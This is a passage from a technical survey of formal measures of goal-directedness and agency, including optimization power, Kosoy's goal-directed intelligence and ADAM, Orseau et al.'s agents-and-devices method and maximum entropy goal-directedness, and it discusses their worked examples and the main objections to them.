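Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after an intervention of this kind. Ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common. For example, if 90% of patients had started with good blood pressure and the treatments had worked equally well for them, A's success rate would be at most 55% and B's at least 90%, so the AI would certainly prefer B. If the AI knows that something about the patients has changed but not what, the observer can never rule out any decision.

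So far the observer has known the AI's utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned its own idea of health, which differs somewhat from the medical marker the observer sees. Suppose that when the marker indicates health, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. Under their bounds, the AI might prefer A by up to 64 points or B by up to 82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the marker, the AI might prefer either treatment by up to 100 points, and the observer can't tell from its past behaviour which one it will choose.

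## Requiring the goal to be simpler than the behaviour

A measurer who attributes a goal to a system should check that the goal makes the system's behaviour simpler to describe. According to Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, the measurer uses up some of the evidence to support the claim that there is a mind, some to work out what it wants, and some to work out how powerful it is. Together, these claims should shorten the description of what happens by more than their own length. Otherwise there is no point in treating the system as an optimizer.

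### Thirty coin flips

Yudkowsky asks how we know that no mind wanted the exact, random-looking result of 30 coin flips. There are 2³⁰ possible strings of heads and tails, about a billion, so it takes 30 bits to write one down. A preference ordering that puts the observed string first gives the coin 30 bits of optimization power, the maximum. But stating that ordering requires stating which string comes first, which also takes 30 bits. Describing the mind and its goal therefore takes a longer message than listing the flips.

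Optimization power is the number of bits that knowing the goal removes from the description of a result, before counting the bits needed to state the explanation. Suppose the coin lands heads in 22 of 30 tosses and the measurer suspects a mind that likes heads. About 8.7 million strings, or 0.8% of the total, have at least 22 heads, so the result scores 7 bits. Someone who already knows that the result is one of these strings needs only 23 bits to identify it, instead of 30. If it takes more than 7 bits to say that there is a mind, that it likes heads and how powerful it is, the explanation makes the full description longer.

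Thirty heads in a row would save all 30 bits, and "the more heads, the better" is a short goal. But "the coin always lands heads" is just as short, so Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that the coin wants to land heads. He adds a second condition, that there must be no better description that doesn't involve a goal. He expects a description with a goal to be better when an observer who disturbs a system can't predict its intermediate steps but can still predict where it will end up.

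A cat in a house with eight rooms might meet this condition. Its owner closes different doors and moves the heater every day, so the cat's route is unpredictable, but the cat is next to the heater every evening. Naming the cat's room takes 3 bits per evening. If it takes 25 bits to say that the cat has a mind, likes warmth and nearly always finds it, this explanation becomes shorter than a list of the cat's rooms only on the ninth evening. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in the comments, conceding that for a single problem, naming the goal may hardly be shorter than naming the result.

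This test depends on the observer as well as the system. Yudkowsky notes that a mind able to model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine might not need to attribute goals to people. Even for the cat, "it is always next to the heater" predicts where it will be in the evening as well as "it likes warmth" does. The goal is more useful only if it also explains how the cat gets there, which means comparing the goal with the cat's whole policy.

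### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy turned this comparison into a formal measure, which she calls goal-directed intelligence. She wanted to know whether behaviour alone can show that a system has a goal. Every policy passes the simplest test, which is whether it is optimal for some utility function and some prior (the probabilities the agent initially assigns to different ways its environment might work). The utility function can reward exactly that policy, or the prior can predict a disaster after any other action, as in the example of the brick and the bomb.

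A limit on the length of the goal and the prior would exclude these cases. But lengths depend on the programming language, so a difference of a few bits means little. Kosoy therefore wanted the policy to be much more complex than the goal and the prior together. Length alone often can't produce such a gap, because the policy can be described as "the best policy for this goal and this prior", which is barely longer than the goal and the prior themselves. For example, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation and choosing the best move, but it would take impractically long to run. So Kosoy counted computing resources as well as length.

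On her definition, a policy π has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

- "At least as well" means that the expected utility of π′, calculated with U and ζ, is no lower than that of π.
- C(π′) and C(U) are the complexities of the policy and the utility function, in bits.
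- ζ₀ is a universal prior, which covers all the environments that programs can describe and gives simpler ones more weight, much as Legg and Hutter's measure does.
- D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the universal prior and the agent's prior. It is meant as a charge for unusual beliefs.

Suppose a robot gets out of mazes quickly. The shortest program for its policy is 420 bits long, but a different policy with a 400-bit program would be just as quick. A robot that keeps its left hand on the wall also gets out eventually, and its policy takes only 60 bits. The table shows the g that each of four possible goals would support, using invented numbers.

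| Goal attributed to the robot | Cost of the goal | Cost of the prior | Simplest policy that does at least as well | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get out quickly | 50 | 20 | 400 | 330 |
| Get out eventually | 45 | 20 | 60 | −5 |
| Do exactly what this robot does | 420 | 0 | 420 | 0 |
| None (all histories are equally good) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The robot's score is the highest g that any pair of goal and prior supports, here 330. The complexity of the robot's program does not raise this score. If wall-following were as quick as the robot's method, the first row would drop to −10, however complex the program was.

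If the goal and the prior are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and a baseline distribution that gives each policy a probability of about 2^(−C). In the first row, the simplest policy that is quick enough has probability 2^(−400). If more complex policies add little to this probability, the robot has exerted about 400 bits of optimization power. Subtracting the 70 bits for its goal and prior leaves 330, as in Yudkowsky's accounting.

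If many complex policies were also quick enough, their probabilities would add up and the robot's optimization power would be lower. Kosoy's overview of her research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), lists as an open problem whether the two ways of scoring always agree up to a constant. A 2021 version uses the probability directly. It takes the agent's goal and prior as given and calculates how unlikely a randomly drawn policy is to do as well as the agent.

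### With and without limits on computation

In the bounded version of the measure, policies are machines with a finite number of internal states. A program prints the circuit that runs such a machine, and C combines the program's length, the circuit's size, the memory the circuit uses, and the time and memory needed to print the circuit. Kosoy compares the resources needed to print the circuit to those needed to train an AI system, and the resources needed to run it to those needed to use the trained system. She takes logarithms of the times, so that searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as writing n bits into the program.

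Each quantity has a weight, and length has a weight of 1. If computing time has a weight of zero, exhaustive search counts as a simple way to play perfect chess, so even a perfect player can't score much. If time has a high weight, exhaustive search counts as complex, and a strong player can score highly. Kosoy believes that raising the weights never lowers a score by more than a constant, so an agent that is very smart when computation has a low weight is still very smart when it has a high one.

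Kosoy first thought that the measure needed these limits, but later found that it also works with plain Kolmogorov complexity. This is possible because the universal prior is made up of computable environments but is not itself computable. "The best policy for this goal and this prior" is therefore not a program, and policies that do nearly as well may need very long programs. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets an infinite score because no computable policy matches it.

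No program can compute this unbounded measure, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity and even deciding which of two policies does better involves the universal prior. Kosoy left open how much computation it would take to find an agent's score under the bounded version.

### The wrapper objection

A commenter on Kosoy's definition raised the construction in which an agent earns a reward only while it does exactly what its policy prescribes. The commenter called this a wrapper, because a few lines of code around the policy turn it into a reward function. Any policy could then count as optimizing a reward function barely more complex than the policy itself. The commenter wondered whether this depends on the policy being deterministic, as it seemed to in the method that *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses to distinguish agents from simpler mechanisms.

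Kosoy replied that the wrapped reward function is about as complex as the policy, so it gives a g of about zero. She regards the overhead as very large rather than small, because a good explanation needs a goal much shorter than the policy.

The commenter still objected that any trick that shortens the reward function also shortens the policy, because one can recover the policy from the wrapper. They asked how the policy could ever be much more complex than the goal. Kosoy correctly answered that this is possible only for reward functions other than the wrapped one. "Get out quickly", for example, doesn't contain the robot's policy, and finding a policy that achieves it takes work. For a policy with no such goal, the wrapper may be the best explanation available, and then the score is about zero, as it should be.

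### Dependence on the programming language

The choice of programming language doesn't matter much for Kolmogorov complexity. A program in one language will run in another if a translator is added, so the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages never differ by more than the length of a translator. But universal intelligence uses complexities as exponents when it weights environments. If a translator takes 500 bits, a change of language can multiply an environment's weight by up to 2⁵⁰⁰, enough to make one environment outweigh all the others.

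*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a bad choice of language can severely distort AIXI's behaviour. For any computable policy, such as "always press A", Leike and Hutter construct a language that gives a very high weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. They call the resulting prior dogmatic because AIXI keeps following the policy, however arbitrary, to avoid losing all future reward.

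For example, suppose the prior makes AIXI about 99% sure of the punishment, and rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. Disobeying can then earn at most 0.0099 on average, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects obedience to earn more than 0.01. Experience never corrects the belief, because while AIXI obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary ones predict the same observations. Such a prior could make AIXI guess only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, while random guessing would get half right.

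Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about universal intelligence:

- If AIXI uses a dogmatic prior, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
- If AIXI stays the same and the tester changes the language of the test, AIXI can score almost 0 while other agents score almost 1.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a language in which it scores almost as high as any policy can.

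They therefore call the measure entirely subjective. Accepting only languages with a short translator to and from some reference language would not remove the subjectivity, because the choice of reference language would be just as arbitrary. Ten years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

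According to Kosoy, a change of language changes goal-directed intelligence only by a constant, and doesn't affect whether a policy has an infinite score. This is an advantage over universal intelligence, but if the translator between the languages takes 500 bits, the robot's score of 330 could be an artefact of the language. Only scores much larger than the translator's length are meaningful, and real agents' scores may not be that large.

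### Hiding the policy in the prior

Kosoy also claims that her measure leaves no way to cheat by encoding the policy in the utility function or the prior. This holds for the utility function, but her original definition doesn't seem to rule out dogmatic priors.

Suppose an agent presses A or B 1,000 times, following a sequence that someone produced by tossing a coin. The policy has no purpose, and the shortest program for it almost certainly takes about 1,000 bits. Now we attribute two things to the agent:

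1. Its goal is to avoid explosions. This costs 20 bits.
2. It gives half its belief to the universal prior and half to an environment where a bomb goes off at the first press that departs from the sequence. This costs at most 1 bit, because the divergence is small whenever the universal prior keeps a large share of the weight.

A policy that departs from the sequence has at most a 50% chance of avoiding an explosion, and the agent's policy has a better chance. Any policy that does at least as well as the agent's must therefore contain the whole sequence, which takes about 1,000 bits. The agent gets a g of about 979, even though it only copied coin tosses.

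The version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* doesn't have this problem. Kosoy calls it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

g(π) = the maximum over U and M of [ the smallest K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

Here π′ again ranges over the policies that do at least as well as π. M is a universal machine, in effect a programming language, and the agent's prior is the universal prior for that language. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes both the goal and the language.

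A language whose prior favours one sequence of presses has to contain that sequence, so the explanation with the bomb now takes about 1,000 bits and g drops to about zero. In Leike and Hutter's figures, a translator that runs a dogmatic language on an ordinary one needs up to about as many extra bits as the policy the dogmatic language enforces, but a translator in the other direction needs only 7 bits in the example with the 0.01 threshold. The original definition counted something like the shorter translator, while ADAM counts the longer one.

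A computable policy's score can't exceed roughly its own Kolmogorov complexity. Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the language used to measure Kolmogorov complexity still changes the score only by a constant.

ADAM in this form doesn't count computing time, and a commenter pointed out that some very capable agents may therefore score low. A short program could approximate the best policy for a goal by an enormous search. Specifying the length of the search needn't make the program much longer, because a fast-growing function can express a gigantic number in a few symbols. The program would pursue its goal extremely well, yet it might score little more than the few bits that specify the search. Kosoy agreed this was important and said she expects the unbounded version to be only a toy model. A realistic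 version would have to account for the computation used, as her earlier bounded version does.

### Whether it separates goals from competence

Kosoy presented one of her conjectures as opposing Armstrong's thesis that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences. Her measure does exclude the degenerate pairs of planner and reward function. An agent that ignores its reward function doesn't count as having one, and a reward function built from the policy is too complex to qualify.

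Requiring a simple goal doesn't rule out the possibility that the agent has the reverse goal and fails at it completely. Kosoy's measure rules this out by giving credit only for doing well at the attributed goal. Under the reverse goal, the same behaviour is the worst possible, so every policy does at least as well and g can't be much above zero.

A chess player who gets checkmated in every game, even by opponents who try to avoid checkmating him, can get a high score for wanting to lose, because losing this consistently is difficult. If he wants to win but has a bizarre defect that reverses all his plans, the measure attributes the wrong goal to him. Most people wouldn't worry about this case, because they share the normative assumption that agents usually have some success in getting what they want. Kosoy's definition contains that assumption from the start, so the measure doesn't refute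 Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

A commenter objected that Kosoy's conjecture, even if true, wouldn't let anyone infer an agent's utility function, because different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that she didn't necessarily need to identify the goal, only to produce behaviour that serves it. If the observed agent is already optimal, copying it is enough. She hoped for results about agents that do as well as their limited computing power allows, so that a more powerful machine could pursue the same goal better.

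*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* develops this into a proposal for AI. The AI would receive a person's policy and pursue the same goals much more effectively. Kosoy calls this superimitation. She notes that one can presumably infer a goal precisely only from an agent with an extremely high score, but such an agent is already close to optimal and leaves nothing to improve. With a lower score, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of better optimization. She suggests giving the AI more computing power than the person has, so that it can do better even where the person already makes the best use of limited resources.

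Critics have also objected to treating people as agents with a utility function at all. Kosoy answers that researchers should start with the simplest model, in which a person is a single agent, and extend it only once they understand it well and can see that it fails. This is a sensible way to develop a theory, but at least for now the model leaves out the systematic biases that make the planner so hard to infer.

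### Open conjectures

Most of what Kosoy would like to know about the measure is still unproven. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes these problems:

- Chance rarely produces goal-directedness. More exactly, if a program generates policies at random, their average score should be at most about the program's own complexity. Random behaviour can be very complex, so a measure that failed this test would confuse complexity with purpose. The coin-toss example suggests that the original definition does fail it.
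- Scores should not have large gaps. Kosoy asks for a slowly growing function f such that, for every n, some policy scores between n and f(n).
- It is unclear how well small machines can score. A machine with n internal states takes at most about n × log n bits to describe, which limits its score. Kosoy asks whether there are machines of arbitrarily large size whose scores grow at least in proportion to n.

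Kosoy conjectured that a highly goal-directed agent has a well-defined goal. Her original version says that if a policy scores very high for two different combinations of goal and prior, the best policy for one combination should be almost as good for the other. In the comments, Kosoy wrote that she thought her formal statement of this was false, though another version might work.

She tried again in 2023 with a narrower conjecture, which assumes the measurer already knows the agent's prior. If AIXI has the same policy for two utility functions, then in the neighbourhood of any history, one function should be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A reader doubted this and gave the example of a program that plays Go. Changing the value of a position that never comes up in good play from −1 to −1.01 would not change the winning strategy.

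Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated is false. If you change any utility function to zero after some action that the policy never takes, the policy is still optimal. Another reader described two utility functions for which always choosing the same action is optimal, although neither is a local copy of the other. But that policy is too simple to have a high score, so the example doesn't rule out a conjecture restricted to policies with infinite scores. Kosoy has since added a note that other versions of the conjecture might be true.

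## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kosoy's score is very hard to calculate. A more practical test of an attributed goal is how well it predicts what the agent does. If assuming that a mouse wants cheese helps an observer predict which way it will turn, that is evidence that the mouse pursues cheese, and the size of the improvement in prediction can serve as a score. Dennett also justifies the intentional stance by how well it predicts behaviour.

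It is not enough for a goal to fit the behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test of fit that checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that has beliefs and acts optimally on them. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that one can interpret any system as trying to bring about some event, so fit to behaviour alone excludes nothing. They also prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs exactly when it is deterministic. A belief like the brick's about the bomb is enough to make a deterministic policy the only optimal one. A policy that chooses at random is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do equally well, so it can't be the only optimal one.

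McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief will rarely be a useful explanation of a real agent, but their framework cannot rank explanations. A measurer can rank them by how well they predict behaviour if the measurer lists the candidate goals in advance or penalizes complicated ones. Otherwise, a goal made to fit the behaviour would always rank first.

### Agents and devices

In 2018, Orseau and colleagues proposed a way to calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its inputs and outputs alone. They compare two kinds of explanation for the system's behaviour. A device is a rule that maps the system's past inputs and outputs to its next output. An agent is a goal, plus the assumption that the system pursues it fairly well. Every system can be described both ways, so the probability depends on how well each kind of description predicts behaviour for its length.

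Three examples from Dennett compare describing a system by its goal with describing its mechanism. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A system can therefore count as an agent even if it only reacts.

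The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

1. Give "device" and "agent" a prior probability of 1/2 each.
2. Divide the first half among all the devices under consideration and the second half among all the goals.
3. Calculate how probable the observed actions are if the system is a device (M_d) and if it is an agent (M_g), averaging over the devices and the goals.
4. The probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d).

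Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume an error rate ε. At each step, the agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The measurer doesn't know ε, so they average over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose a system moves ten times, each time in one of four directions, and exactly one direction is best for any given goal. A goal for which all ten moves were best gives the sequence a probability of 1/11. A goal for which nine were best gives it 1/330. Guessing directions at random gives it about one in a million, so one mistake does little to discredit the goal.

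The general version of the method weights devices and goals by program length, but a device's program can contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. Penalizing devices for computing time removes this limit, but it can make everything look like an agent, because agents are not penalized for the time they spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for a goal's length.

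They tested a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only possible goals. The devices could react only to their last move and the kind of square ahead, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The table shows how surprising the path is under each explanation, measured in nats as the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability. Lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 nats means a tenfold difference in probability.

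| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 99.999% |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 1 |
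| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

For the path that turns at walls, the paper's posterior probability doesn't match the surprises it reports, but the chance of an agent is below one in ten million either way.

The path that changes direction is classified as an agent's only because the goal is allowed to change, with a probability that shrinks over time. If the goal must stay fixed, the surprise rises to 92.1 and the path is clearly classified as a device's.

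These results show that the method gives sensible answers on simple cases, but the researchers chose the paths themselves, and there is no independent fact about which ones an agent produced. The method also counts a triangle as an agent only if it seeks one of the four balloons, so a triangle whose goal was to run in circles or stay away from walls would count as a device.

Another problem is that the method is 92% sure that the triangle on the random path is a device, although neither explanation predicts the path as well as blind guessing. Guessing each direction with a probability of 1/4 gives a surprise of 138.6, lower than that of either explanation.

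### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal's predictions with uniform guessing. In its main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid and sees cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The hypothesis is that the mouse wants the cheese, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 otherwise.

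"It wants the cheese" doesn't yet predict anything definite, because the mouse may be good or bad at getting what it wants. The measure therefore considers every level of success:

1. For each expected utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. Random here means having the highest entropy, so this policy assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For the mouse, these policies are "go towards the cheese with probability q", for every q from 0 to 1.
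2. Calculate how well each policy predicts the mouse. The accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the mouse did.
3. Subtract the accuracy of uniform guessing, which is ln(1/2), or −0.69.
4. The highest result is the score.

| Predicted probability of going towards the cheese | Accuracy | Gain over uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.53 | 0.17 |
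| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −∞ | −∞ |

The mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit, because a prediction of 1 is then always right. As a formula, for a policy π and a utility function U:

MEG(π, U) = the maximum over π′ of the average of Σ [ln π′(action) − ln(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The π′ are the most random policies for U. The average is over what happens when the agent follows π, the sum is over its decisions, and n is the number of options at each decision. In problems where the next state depends only on the present state and action, each level of success has exactly one most random policy. This policy chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their value for the goal, at a rate set by a parameter β. A computer can find the best β by repeatedly raising it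 if the agent achieves more than predicted and lowering it if the agent achieves less.

The search stops when the predicted behaviour has the same expected utility as the agent's. In such problems, if U is known, the score is therefore the smallest departure from uniform choice needed to match the agent's expected utility. This score resembles Garrabrant's proposal to score optimization by the smallest disturbance of the baseline, but it applies to actions instead of outcomes.

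MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties:

- Rescaling U or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. This is an advantage of trying every β. With β fixed at 1, the accuracy for the mouse that always finds the cheese would be −0.13, and doubling the utilities would raise it to −0.018.
- The score is never below zero or above the sum of ln(n) over all decisions. Uniformly random choice scores zero, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the only optimal one.
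- An agent scores zero for any utility that its actions can't affect. All policies then achieve the same expected utility, so the most random of them is uniform guessing.

An agent that follows one of many optimal policies scores less than the maximum, because the most random optimal policy spreads its predictions over all of them. The score is zero for a constant utility function, which fits any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one.

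### Agents that minimize utility

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 nats for the goal of getting it. This is because the most random policies include some that do worse than chance, and one of these, which goes towards the cheese with probability 0, predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the agent's performance is to be an accident. Alexander and Hutter gave a similar argument for taking the absolute value of universal intelligence.

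The player who loses ten rounds of the finger game illustrates the drawback, scoring 6.9 nats whether the attributed goal is to win or to lose. Giving both goals the same score avoids having to choose between a player who is good at losing and one who is trying to win but is very bad at it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this choice can't be made from behaviour. But anyone who takes a score of 6.9 nats for winning to mean that the player wants to win will usually be wrong. Orseau and colleagues' method has the same feature when there are two options. Because it allows error rates up to 1, both goals give the ten losses a probability of 1/11.

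MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could easily be made negative whenever the agent does worse than a random policy. The player would then score −6.9 for the goal of winning and 6.9 for the goal of losing. Reporting the sign seems clearly better, since it takes almost no extra computation and anyone relying on the agent needs to know it. Using the sign to infer whether the agent wants a goal or its opposite still requires the normative assumption that agents do better than chance at getting what they want.

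### Predictable but weak agents

An agent can score highly while having little effect on the world. Suppose a faulty gate makes the mouse's choice almost irrelevant, so that it gets the cheese 51% of the time if it goes towards it and 49% of the time if it goes away. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is following the only optimal policy, so it scores the maximum of 0.69 nats. The original mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time but scores only 0.19. The order is reversed for optimization power, which averages 0.51 bits for the mouse at the gate, 0.8 for the original mouse and 0.5 for random movement.

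This follows from the first two properties. The gate shrinks the difference in expected utility between the two directions by a factor of 50. That is equivalent to dividing all utilities by 50, which leaves the score unchanged.

The number of decisions also affects the score more than their importance does. An agent that chooses between two buttons a thousand times can score up to 693 nats, even if the buttons only switch a lamp on and off. An agent that makes a single choice between two options can score at most 0.69 nats, however important the choice is.

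Ignoring agents' power is an advantage when comparing how determined they are. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) removes the effect of power in a different way, by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. Full use scores 1, random performance scores 0, and worse-than-random performance scores below 0. An agent that measures blocks badly won't build the highest tower, but it scores 1 if it does its best. This method requires a separate test of the agent's capabilities, and a score above 1 would show that the tester had underestimated them.

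### When the goal is unknown

If the measurer doesn't know the agent's goal, MEG scores the agent against each candidate utility function and keeps the highest score. Adding candidates can therefore raise the score but never lower it. In the mouse example, searching over candidates doesn't change the score. If only the cheese matters, there are effectively three utility functions, which assign getting the cheese a higher, lower or equal value compared with not getting it. The first two give the same score and the third gives zero.

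If the class of utility functions is large enough, the measure becomes trivial. When utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the measurer choose target variables, such as positions in the maze, that leave out the actions. They also mention the alternative of penalizing complex utility functions, as Kosoy does. If the target variables leave out too much, however, the score can be too low. For example, an agent that fetches whatever it is told to fetch may not look goal-directed unless the target variables include the instruction.

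The measure gives high scores to means as well as ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. Suppose someone is saving for a house and can affect next year's purchase only through next month's bank balance. Assigning each balance the expected utility of what follows from it leads to the same predictions as assigning utilities to the purchase itself. A tester can therefore find evidence of long-term goals without waiting for the final outcome, but can't tell from the score whether the person wants money or a house.

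They tested the method in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth 10 points, a cliff square −10 and every other square −1. When they treated the goal as unknown, they used a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behaviour. They enlarged the goal area from one square to four and scored an optimal agent in nats at each size.

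| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier, because success is then weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. The score does fall overall, although it rises slightly from three goal squares to four. The network's score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better. With one goal square, the network's score is lower than the actual reward's. The search can miss the best utility function, so its scores are only lower bounds.

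A second experiment made the agent act at random some of the time. With 10% random moves, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% both were below 0.1. The score for the actual reward is probably so low at 10% because it depends only on how much reward the agent collects, and a few random moves next to a cliff lose a lot of reward.

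Both experiments show that the highest-scoring goal may not be the actual one. When 10% of the agent's moves were random, the network's goal scored about eleven times as high as the reward for which the agent's other moves were optimal. A high score for an unknown goal is good evidence that the behaviour is organized around some goal in the chosen class, but much weaker evidence of which one.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

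*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several of its objections concern MEG.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the definition is too permissive, using the example of a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at getting cheese there, so wandering at random looks the same as looking for cheese. But MEG is zero for every mouse in this grid, because no mouse can affect whether it gets any. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all mice count as equally goal-directed. MEG is also zero for their stone that craves cheese but can't move, and for their mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, because the score is zero whenever every path has the same utility.

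The example still shows a gap in MEG. A hungry mouse that systematically searches every corner of the empty grid also scores zero, because MEG evaluates moves by what they can achieve in the actual grid, not what the mouse believes they can achieve. The obvious remedy is to test the mouse in grids that sometimes contain cheese. Orseau and colleagues' framework also allows for an agent that is uncertain about its environment, though their experiments didn't use this feature.

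Rajcic and Søgaard also object that goals come in different degrees of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. Experiments can separate some of these. If the tester swaps the cheese for another piece and the mouse still goes for it, the mouse didn't want only the original piece. But there will always be finer distinctions that no test has covered. The level of detail also affects the score. In CliffWorld, the same agent gets 18.9 nats for reaching any of the four goal squares and 35.4 for what is apparently a narrower goal. MEG can only score each version of the goal. If the measurer keeps the highest score, this favours narrow goals unless extra detail is penalized.

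Another example has two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. What each mouse should do depends on what the other will do, so the diagram of influences contains a loop, which MEG's causal models don't allow. Methods from game theory can handle loops, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone working out how two rational mice would behave. Scoring one mouse is easier if the measurer knows how the other actually behaves and treats it as part of the environment. The score then applies only to that opponent. If the second mouse is so fast that it always gets the cheese, the first mouse can't affect the result and scores zero, although it would score 0.69 alone. In larger settings, where people and AI systems keep adapting to each other, the measurer would rarely know the others' policies well enough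 to score an agent this way.

Looking inside the agent might avoid some of these problems, and MacDermott and colleagues think it could help. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about this too. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence against looking inside the agent, because a network's weights determine what it does. If the two tasks call for different behaviour, a better method should find the difference.

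Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may have practical value, but ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate. Their main claim is that a score describes how well a system fits a modelling framework rather than a property of the system alone.

### Dependence on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of any measure of agency. They start from a definition with four conditions and claim that each requires a choice by the observer:

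- An agent has a boundary. A person feeling their way with a stick may or may not include the stick.
- It is the source of its actions. Whether it counts as the source depends on which causal variables the observer puts in the model.
- It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so the observer needs a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones.
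- It adapts to what it senses. A policy that reacts differently to different inputs looks adaptive, but it is also a single fixed rule that never changes.

Abel and colleagues call this set of choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they say a formal definition of frames and a proof are still to come. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, since they suggest that predictive power could guide the choice between frames.

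MEG depends on the measurer's frame, which includes the choice of what the agent is responding to. Suppose the original mouse can't see the cheese but always follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time. The mouse scores 0.19 nats if the measurer models its moves as a response to where the cheese is. It scores 0.69 nats if the measurer models the same moves as a response to the smell, because following the smell is then the only optimal policy.

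The score also depends on the situations the agent meets. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that can only turn left gets the full 0.69 nats. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, the mouse isn't an agent if it still turns left when the tester moves the cheese to the right. But the definition gives only a yes or no, and it too depends on the choice of variables. MacDermott and colleagues show that the answer for the same mouse can change depending on whether the modeller has labelled some variables as "mechanisms". They suggest that calculating MEG under interventions might combine the advantages of both approaches.

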